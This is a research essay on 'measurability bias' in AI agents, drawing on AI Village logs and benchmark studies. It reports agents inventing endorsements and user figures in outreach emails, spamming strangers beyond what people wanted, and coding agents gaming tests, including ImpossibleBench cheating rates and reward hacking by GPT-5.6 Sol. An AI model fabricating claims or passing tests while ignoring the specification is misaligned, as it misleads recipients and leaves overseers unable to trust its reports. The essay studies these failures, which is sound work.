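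A direct test has to change an answer's length without changing its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this by showing language models an answer beside a copy padded with filler. It also shows them a complete answer beside one with part missing. A judge that relied only on length would prefer the longer answer in both pairs, while a good judge would prefer the complete answer but not the padded copy.

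Three of the five judges clearly favoured padding, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the unpadded answer. All four could usually tell when an answer left out something useful, and even the worst of them recognised the complete answer 88 percent of the time.

Some reward models are biased toward verbose answers and others toward concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the correct answers to school maths problems. DeBERTa chose correctly 84 percent of the time when the correct answer was verbose but about half the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. One from the Allen Institute for AI was right 81 percent of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56 percent when it was verbose. Training an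 agent with that model as the judge might make the agent too brief.

Long answers may also be a sign of uncertainty. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models used more words than they needed even when told to be concise. Their verbose answers were often less accurate, and the models tended to be verbose where other measures showed they were unsure. If agents do the same over longer periods, a growing number of documents could mean an agent doesn't know how to proceed. This would fit the ten days the Village agents spent describing tests, though nobody has checked whether it holds for work on that scale.

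Evaluators can reduce the advantage of padding by scoring it separately. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each report on quality, redundancy and factual accuracy. To measure redundancy, a language model checks pairs of paragraphs for repetition. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its scores closely matched those of three human experts on 120 reports. This method would catch a report that makes the same point five times, but it would help less with Hall's constitution, where every clause might say something new and the agents would still have had no time left for policy.

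## Emails, subscribers and reach: agents asked to do good or find an audience

In late 2025, agents in the AI Village tried to reduce poverty, be kind to strangers and find readers. All three aims depend on how other people respond, whereas an agent can upload another video or fill another spreadsheet row without anyone's help. The agents often waited days for a response, if one came at all, but they could see at once how many messages they had sent.

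### From a benefits screener to an email campaign

During the poverty goal of October 2025, the agents first hoped to find users for their benefits screener on Reddit. They wrote a separate post for each forum and prepared links to show where visitors came from. According to AI Digest's AI-written summary, the first agent that tried to post on 27 October was blocked, and the next day a staff member warned that there might be no human helpers to post for them. Several other agents tried and were blocked too. Gemini 2.5 Pro then told the team to give up on Reddit and write to charities.

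This was a reasonable change of plan, since a charity that adopted the screener could have shown it to many poor families. By the end of the day the agents had contacted more than 50 organisations. Some replied automatically that they would answer within five business days, but the goal ended in three. The agents sent follow-ups marked "TODAY ONLY" and wrote to more than 20 others. They couldn't make charities decide faster, so the number of organisations contacted was one of the few figures they could still raise.

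There is no sign that the agents set a target for this number. They kept going until they had contacted every organisation on their tracking sheet, so they may have just been finishing a list. They spent the last day trying to add two missing spaces to a configuration file, which did not increase any total.

### How Heifer's refusal became an endorsement

Only one organisation, the anti-poverty charity Heifer International, gave a real answer. It replied separately to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, declining both times. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* gives the fullest account of what followed and reproduces many of the agents' emails.

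Heifer replied only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the screener, and that they could use this as "social proof". Kozobarich adds that the agents recorded the supposed validation in their memories as something to include in all future outreach.

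The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the screener loaded, although another agent, o3, had run the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener and invented one or two more charities that were about to do the same. Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", even though its memory contained the refusal. In another email, an agent claimed that Heifer's teams were using the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and that it had cut their manual screening time by 90 percent.

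The agents had not measured either figure, and were using them to persuade the reader rather than to track their own progress. Soon afterwards, while promoting a puzzle game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up player numbers. Its reasoning listed "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Chang, Kirgios and colleagues found that people tend to favour options described in numbers. An agent may therefore invent numbers because it expects them to impress readers, which is a different problem from measurability bias.

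Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. She thinks they most likely held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Sonnet's misreading of the refusal can't be the whole cause, because the agents also made false claims about the puzzle game, where there was no refusal to misread. Most of the Claude agents began the game's email campaign truthfully and started to make things up after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up, and Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted it.

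Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also wrote only seven, but it repeated the Heifer claim and made up endorsements. Seven emails from one copy of each model are too few to show that Gemini models are more honest in general.

### Reconciling the email totals

Published totals for these emails range from 60 to 300, mainly because they cover different periods and count different things. The poverty figure below comes from AI Digest's summary of that goal, and the puzzle-game figure comes from its timeline.

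| What the total covers | Emails | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty goal | 60–70 or more | A language model, for AI Digest |
| Puzzle-game goal, first 11 days | More than 120 | A language model, for AI Digest |
| Both goals, attempts by Claude agents | About 300 | Tekofsky |
| Both goals, emails by Claude agents that reached someone | A few dozen | Tekofsky |

The first two totals add up to at least 180. The puzzle-game total dates from before that goal ended, so later emails would account for some of the remaining 120. Follow-ups and failed attempts may account for the rest. Tekofsky's figures are probably more reliable, since the model-written summaries seem to rely heavily on the agents' own reports. For example, the poverty summary mentions only three returned emails on the first day and "several more" on the second. That is hard to reconcile with her finding that the agents had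 invented most of the addresses, unless they invented nearly all of them for the puzzle game.

Some retellings suggest that 300 people received these emails. An earlier version of Tekofsky's article said the agents "sent" about 300, but the current version says they "attempted to send" them.

The invented addresses also show why the number of emails sent was a poor guide. If one attempt in eight reaches a person, and one in 50 of those people replies with interest, 70 attempts would produce an average of about 0.18 interested replies. Sending twice as many would raise this to 0.35, and using only correct addresses would raise it to 1.4. Looking up an address on a charity's website takes much less than eight times the work of writing an email. But an email to an invented address added as much to the total as one to a real address, so an agent that judged its progress by the total had no reason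 to check.

### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025 the staff asked ten agents to spend Christmas week doing "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) prints the kickoff message in full. An act counted only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The staff also recommended trying many approaches and warned the agents not to cluster on the same one.

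The agents were given a measure, the number of confirmed acts. It was a fairly good one, because an agent could raise it only by pleasing somebody.

The agents asked to do good replaced that goal with a number they could raise alone. Many of them sent thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and bloggers. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The AI-written summary counts 118 "verified acts" by Christmas Eve, where the agents had verified that their emails had gone out, and 157 acts by Christmas Day. It identifies only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

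One of these emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) used the Village's public logs to reconstruct how this happened. Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. It typed the message over several short sessions and then followed a procedure that the agents called "Law M", checking that it had clicked the send button, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", that its sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59, and that the new email was at the top. It then announced "Act #3 COMPLETE" and began looking for a fourth recipient.

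None of these checks could show whether Pike appreciated the email. Opus may have planned to check for replies later, but it declared the act complete as soon as it sent the email. GPT-5.2 went further and wrote "no reply needed" in the subject line of a message to The Carpentries, an educational charity. It may have meant to save the charity's time, but this also made the required confirmation less likely.

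One possible explanation is that the agents forgot the condition, since they work from summaries of their earlier sessions. The AI Village blog says the staff try to prevent such lapses by including a reminder of the current goal in each agent's standing instructions. If the reminder that week included the condition, the agents still had it in their instructions while they counted sent emails.

The staff also encouraged volume by asking for as many acts as possible. The kindness goal is therefore a mixed case, because the idea of counting acts came from the staff, but the agents replaced the staff's definition of an act with an easier one.

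### The complaints and the new rule

In a post on Bluesky, Pike attacked the environmental and social costs of AI and the idea of a machine thanking him for striving for simpler software. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. Dan Abramov, another programmer, told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop."

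According to the AI-written summary, the agents discovered the last two complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day. This is probably wrong, since the logs show that Opus 4.5 emailed van Rossum at 18:28.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, responded to Willison's article. He said the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the staff had not properly considered the problem. They had now changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited emails, and he thought they should probably have done so during the poverty goal. He defended giving the agents email accounts, arguing that the project studies real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the emails had wasted very little of people's time.

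Willison thought the Village's staff had misunderstood the problem. Their article about the earlier emails focused on false claims, but he objected to agents contacting strangers at all without a person reviewing the message. On this view, even an accurate, well-written thank-you email would have been a mistake. A better measure of the agents' work would therefore have had to include the burden on people who did not want to hear from them, most of whom would never have written back to complain.

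The new rule barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. Less than an hour later, the staff extended it to comments and proposed changes on GitHub, where the agents had begun preparing contributions to other people's software. The agents complied. They wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and, at a viewer's suggestion, built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked the staff for permission to launch it, but the staff had not answered when the goal ended.

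### Subscribers on Substack

The Substack goal, which began on 17 November 2025, was less specific. In the message printed in AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), each agent was asked to create a blog, write on any topic, "establish an audience", respond to other bloggers and join a scene. The message did not mention subscribers or any number.

Strictly speaking, then, an agent that tracked subscribers had chosen that count, but the choice is weak evidence of measurability bias. The message also told agents to grow their audience, and growth is hard to judge without a number. A subscriber has at least decided to receive the blog, so the subscriber count is a much closer proxy for an audience than the number of posts an agent has published.

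The agents also tracked engagement and comments. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a human observer's account of one day of the goal, mentions a message from Opus 4.5 headed "Substack Engagement Update". It reports that Sonnet 4.5 then set out to answer a reader's comment on its own blog and found that the comment was on Opus's blog. The agents also disagreed about the number of comments on o3's farewell post, where o3 saw nine and Haiku 4.5 saw seven.

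Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to post comments on blogs about data analysis. The comments told how a dashboard for the puzzle game had shown one visitor when there had been 121. The agents reported reaching "50 nodes", apparently meaning places where they had posted the story, with a 100 percent success rate. That rate measured whether they had managed to post, not whether anyone had read the comments or visited the agents' blogs. Joining a conversation would have been better than posting one story in 50 places.

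Other work took the agents further from their mandate than counting did. When o3 had trouble with an automated process on GitHub, several of them stopped blogging and spent days helping to fix it. Opus 4.5 later called this gullibility.

Opus 4.5 had the most successful blog. Tekofsky reports that it gained 98 subscribers in one week and had 106 when she wrote her review of the year. She credits the agents with writing posts and engaging with readers, but notes that their audience was often people who already followed the Village. Opus may therefore have been better at keeping the attention of existing followers than at finding new readers. The small increase after the goal fits this explanation, but it could also be because Opus stopped working on the blog.

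### One-Million-Reach and the 2026 fundraiser

The staff at least set the direction for these three goals. The agents had more freedom in May 2025, after their first charity fundraiser, when the staff had not given them a new goal. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* describes how they began to plan a project called "One-Million-Reach".

This looks like a clear case of agents choosing a count as their goal, although the only evidence is a name in an AI-written summary. Reach usually means the number of people who see something, and nobody had asked for a million, but people also name campaigns after ambitious round numbers. AI Digest's timeline also shows that the plan was short-lived. Within days the agents were writing a collaborative story and then planning an event for 100 people. The staff made a similar event the next official goal, and about 25 people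 came.

In April 2026, the staff asked the agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. This fundraiser is more informative because the amount raised was easy to count and close to the aim. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The first fundraiser had brought in $1,984.

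The agents watched the donation total. They set a goal of $5,000 on their donation page (AI Village, 2026). They also tried to beat the previous year's result, which they mistakenly thought was $232. The real figure was more than eight times higher. They celebrated passing $232 by three dollars in *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, a post by the agent gemini-3-1-pro.

The agents watched the donation total, but Kozobarich found that they put more effort into proving that the campaign was trustworthy than into reaching people who might give. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the official payment links instead of trusting the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced a "confirmed" total of $115 from three supporters and linked to a machine-readable version of the figures. Donors need to know that a donation link is genuine,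 but better proof makes no difference to people who have never heard of the campaign.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says that the agents also advertised mostly to other AI agents, on websites built for them. On one such site, which had 37 writers, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An AI agent reached this way could at best ask its owner to donate, and gemini-3-1-pro did urge other agents to do so.

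The fundraiser is evidence against a simple version of measurability bias, in which agents always pursue whatever is easiest to count. Dollars were easiest to count, because the donation page counted them, but the agents spent much of their time on pages, checks and comments, which they could produce without persuading anyone.

The agents also had fewer ways to reach people than in 2025. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro mentions a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. Kozobarich accepts that the rule made outreach harder but thinks the agents were still wrong to treat proof as the main obstacle to donations. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to a loss of human interest. People could no longer join the agents' chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty.

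### Models trained to win an audience

None of the Village's agents had been trained on replies from charities or blog subscribers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did train models on an audience's choices and measured their accuracy before and after.

The researchers had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models wrote two versions of each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought and picked the version they preferred. The researchers then trained the writing model to produce the version the majority chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience would say.

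In tests on new items, the simulated audience compared the trained models' messages with those of the original models. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had made no difference. GPT-4o separately checked each message for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
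|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

El and Zou describe the best-known result, in the first row, as a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The second figure is correct but can mislead, because the share of false posts rose from a very low level and more than 95 percent of posts still passed the check. Some of the errors were small. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

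Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims, so winning an audience doesn't always reduce accuracy. In sales, Qwen made more misleading claims although it gained almost nothing from them. Popularity and inaccuracy are therefore less consistently linked than the paper's title suggests.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of personality, the models' win rates were generally higher. Misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false claims in the election task stayed about the same on average. In the social media task, Qwen's false claims rose by 77 percent with text feedback and fell by 12 percent with the simpler method.

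Two checks involved real people. In the first, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, close to the result with the simulated audience. In the second, the researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on only 20 examples of each type of problem. The judgements differed on two to four of each 20, which leaves some doubt about changes of one or two percentage points.

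The researchers chose what to count in these experiments, so the results don't show which number an agent would choose for itself. They do show that a model can become less accurate when it is rewarded only for what readers prefer, even when told to stay truthful. The simulated readers could not look anything up. El and Zou suggest that real people might punish false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. For instance, GiveDirectly could have asked Heifer whether it was really using the screener.

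### Whether the agents had anything better to do

The agents may have sent so many emails because they had no other option. For the poverty goal, this is a good explanation of why they turned to email after Reddit blocked them. Sending many messages can also make sense when few people reply.

It doesn't explain how the agents used email. They could have looked up real addresses, told the truth about Heifer, or asked Heifer what kind of tool it would find useful. Each would have improved their chances without new access, though it might have lowered the number of emails they sent in a day.

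The explanation is weaker still for the kindness goal. Gemini 3 Pro had planned to fix bugs in other people's software, and Tekofsky says agents also answered viewers' requests and gave technical support. Someone who has asked for help can easily say whether it was useful, so these activities suited the staff's condition much better than emails to strangers. But Opus 4.5 finished three thank-you emails in about half an hour on Christmas morning, while helping someone properly might have taken all day. The agents could have chosen emails because they were easy as much as because each one raised the total.

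In June 2026, after the ban on unsolicited messages, the staff gave a group of newer agents a similar goal, to "reduce global suffering as much as you can". AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that they built a website of first-aid advice within 11 minutes and expanded it to 14 topics over the week. A staff member asked them to reassess every hour whether their approach was working, and each agent answered that their measured reach was about zero.

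These agents judged their work by its effect on other people, at least when someone asked, and they did not mistake the number of topics for success. But they kept adding to the website because they had no good way to bring people to it. This supports the view that a lack of options was a large part of the problem in 2025 too.

The agents could also have claimed a much larger reach. Kimi K2.6 proposed publishing translations into Spanish, French and Hindi to reach 2.4 billion people. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the files and found the original English text with a language label in front of each line. It refused to publish them because it judged that they would add no reach and could mislead someone in an emergency.

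## Coding agents and passing tests

Programmers can automate much of the kind of checking that Claude Opus 4.8 did on the translations. They write tests, small programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A coding agent can often run a project's tests after every change and try to increase the number that pass. This number is usually a much better measure of the aim than a count of emails, since code that fails a good test is wrong.

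### What a test checks and what it leaves out

Suppose a restaurant app needs a function that splits a bill equally, with shares that add up to the total. An agent writes this in Python, with amounts in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

The `//` sign divides and drops any remainder. The project's two tests check that 3,000 cents split among three people comes to 1,000 each, and that 1,000 cents split among four comes to 250 each. The code passes both, but when three people split 1,000 cents, each pays 333 and the restaurant is a cent short.

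An agent could make this mistake honestly, without seeing the tests. If it had seen them, it could also have passed with much worse code that checked for those two bills and returned the expected shares.

A third test would catch the missing cent, but other faults are harder to test for. The tests would still pass if the code were hard to read, lacked documentation, or duplicated a function already in the project. They would also pass if the customers would rather pay for what they ordered than pay equal shares.

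### How much of the passing code people would accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of the same work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written tests for each. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38 percent of attempts.

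METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand to see whether it was fit to merge, meaning that the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept) could add it with little further work. None of the 15 was fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows what was wrong with them.

| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
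|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests for the change | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emojis. Its code was correct, but it was longer than the human version and did not use the project's existing function for counting characters. The agent also left gaps in the tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix this change in 15 minutes, and that the four passing attempts would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for a typical task. The passing code was therefore still a useful start.

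Four passing attempts are too few to show how common each defect is. METR's own staff judged the work, and the two projects had stricter standards than most software projects.

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes addressed 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Five models wrote them, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They did not know which changes AI agents had written, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

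METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. For example, if they accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50 percent. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged across the models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

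Some of these rejections concerned style, but the technology site The Decoder stresses that many of the rejected changes did not fix the underlying problem. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' work look better than it was.

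Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards when the tasks are hard. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, gives Claude Opus 5.5 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. Its graders use a weighted list of criteria for correctness, design and thoroughness, and a change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The scores can't be compared directly with METR's figures because they don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would accept. Both models had scored more than 50 percent on the benchmark's previous version, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria.

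A maintainer's approval of a change is also a proxy for its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes by coding agents that were meant to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' standard, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that maintainability problems were the most common fault in agents' bug fixes that projects had accepted. It had no matching sample of human fixes, so it doesn't show that the agents' work was worse than people's.

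### Tests that fail correct code

Tests can also make an agent's work look worse than it is. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, which OpenAI had released in 2024. Its model o3 had not solved these problems consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

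In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it expects). The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. An agent could solve the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. A further 5.1 percent had other flaws.

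The 59.4 percent comes to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably. METR's March study does not necessarily contradict this, although maintainers who looked at failed changes for 27 problems found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. METR did not choose these changes at random, and they came from just three projects. The two studies also measured different things, since a test that would reject some correct solutions may still correctly reject the change an agent wrote.

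A model can pass a flawed test if it saw the answer during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 remembered that a later version of the software had introduced it, and its reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model was evidently trying to work out the contents of tests it could not see.

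OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some of these tasks had tests that passed incomplete code, like the tests for the restaurant bill. This was the fault human reviewers chose most often in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in a review that relied more on AI agents.

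### ImpossibleBench

An agent that writes a poor change may have tried its best to satisfy both the tests and the written specification. To find out which it puts first, researchers need tasks where it can't satisfy both. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. They used a language model to alter the tests to contradict the specification.

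They did this in two ways. For the restaurant bill, a "one-off" change would replace the correct answer in one test, so that 1,000 cents split among four people had to come to 251 each. A "conflicting" change would keep the test for 250 and add another for 251. Code that follows the specification fails in both versions. An agent that passes has prioritized the tests over the specification, so the researchers call the pass rate a "cheating rate". They discarded altered SWE-bench tests that either the original human solution or the unchanged program could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version, and the puzzles added another 103.

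In the main experiments, agents had instructions not to modify the tests and, if they found a flawed one, to stop and explain the flaw instead of writing code to get around it. But they could read the tests, and they received feedback on failures after each submission.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time. On the conflicting ones, the models cheated 38 percent of the time on average. The table shows three models' results under different conditions on the conflicting tasks.

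| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions with a way to call for human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller improvement than the others |
| o3 | 49% | Not reported | 12% |

Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave the answers the tests expected without doing what the specification said. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5's rate depended heavily on the kind of task, and was just 2.9 percent on the one-off puzzles.

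Instructions had their largest effect on the puzzles. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on the conflicting version. One was to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and another left out the part about passing. With either, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time. With the strictest wording, an instruction to stop if they found a flawed test, the rate fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. The wording made no significant difference to how well the models solved the original puzzles.

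Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary version of the tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests preserved their performance but stopped only one method of cheating.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to affect how evaluators measured a new model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

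METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model tried to uncover the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

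| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

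METR's March study had similarly found that results depended on how success was measured. On the SWE-bench problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the change. This difference does not necessarily mean that the model cheated.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, never did. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and measured whether the models stayed within their permitted scope. A model could stay within that scope and still write code that only satisfies the tests.

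### Is this measurability bias?

Developers usually give a coding agent its tests, so the agent doesn't choose this measure itself. A developer who supplies tests and reports every failure has in effect told the agent that the work is finished when all the tests pass. Tests may also contain information that the description lacks, such as the function name in the diagram problem, so an agent has good reason to take them seriously. When a single test disagrees with the description, the description may even be wrong.

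Claude Opus 4.1 offered a justification of this kind in one of the ImpossibleBench tasks. The specification required it to stop relying on some outdated settings, but the altered test passed only if one of them still took priority. The model kept the outdated behaviour and said this was for compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. On the first reading, many agents that pass an impossible test have misjudged what the user wanted, and an instruction to "pass all tests" makes that mistake easier to understand.

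But the agent can also see the specification and the user's stated intentions. The strict instructions covered what to do about a flawed test, yet GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Those tests could not reasonably be taken to describe what the user wanted, since they required two different answers to the same question. In terms of *v*, *f* and *b*, passing them contributes nothing to the aim and their feedback is misleading, so something else must have made passing attractive.

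The cheating may not have come from a preference for what can be counted. The agents received a failure report after each submission, and they may have cheated to end the task. The results for GPT-5 and o3 support this explanation, because both cheated far less once they could end the task by calling for human help. If they had cheated because they preferred a passing test to a correct program, the extra option should have made little difference. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, whose behaviour may have had another cause.

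A variation on ImpossibleBench could help separate these causes. The agent would receive a written comment from a reviewer who insists on the same wrong answer, instead of a failing test. If agents gave in to the reviewer just as often, they would be deferring to feedback in general, and the count that tests produce would matter little.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is easier to classify. It was reward hacking, and it shows little about which goals the model would choose for itself, because the evaluators had set the measure.

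METR's 2025 study is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. The agent could not see the tests, so it didn't neglect the documentation to pass them. An agent that favoured measurable work should also have done well on formatting, which a program can check in seconds, but this one made many formatting errors even though METR had told it to run any formatting checks the project provided. Training on checkable rewards might still explain why the core function was often the best part of its work, but that would be a difference in ability, not in what the agent chose to pursue.

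The charge of the McNamara fallacy applies more clearly to the people who evaluate agents, since they choose the measure themselves. METR explains that automatic scoring is appealing because the tests are reusable, they run quickly and nobody has to read the code. Those are good reasons to use tests, but they don't justify treating a pass rate as the share of real problems that an agent can solve.

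Agents come closest to choosing their own measure when they write their own tests. *Merged, Not Measured* found 28 accepted changes with tests that could be checked. In 17 of these, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change made the program faster. Programmers often include tests that pass both before and after a change to make sure they haven't broken anything, so this is not necessarily deceptive. It is also an odd fit for measurability bias, because speed is easy to measure, and a timing that the maintainers could repeat would have been better evidence than the agents' tests.

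## Controlled tests of which subgoal an agent picks

In the AI Village, the work that agents could count was usually also the work they could finish soonest, so we can't tell from their logs whether countability or speed attracted them. An experiment can separate the two by changing one feature of a task and keeping the rest fixed. Nobody appears to have published such a test of countability in agents, but several experiments have tested other influences on what an agent does next.

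### Heating a mug before putting it down

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands such as "go to", "take" and "heat". Some of its tasks have two parts that the agent can do in either order, like putting two pencils in a drawer. In others the order matters, as when the agent has to heat a mug before putting it on a side table.

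Three of the six were decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each one a probability instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI made JEV, Perplexity made Decider v1.2 from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI built GPT Decisions on GPT-6 Luna. For comparison, the researchers had Qwen and Luna choose from the same options. They tested Qwen twice, once by asking it to write out its probabilities and once by reading them from the first token of its answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

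| Model | Two objects, any order | Clean first | Heat first | Cool first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 70.8 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 18.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 79.2 | 22.2 | 31.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen, first token | 75.0 | 33.3 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

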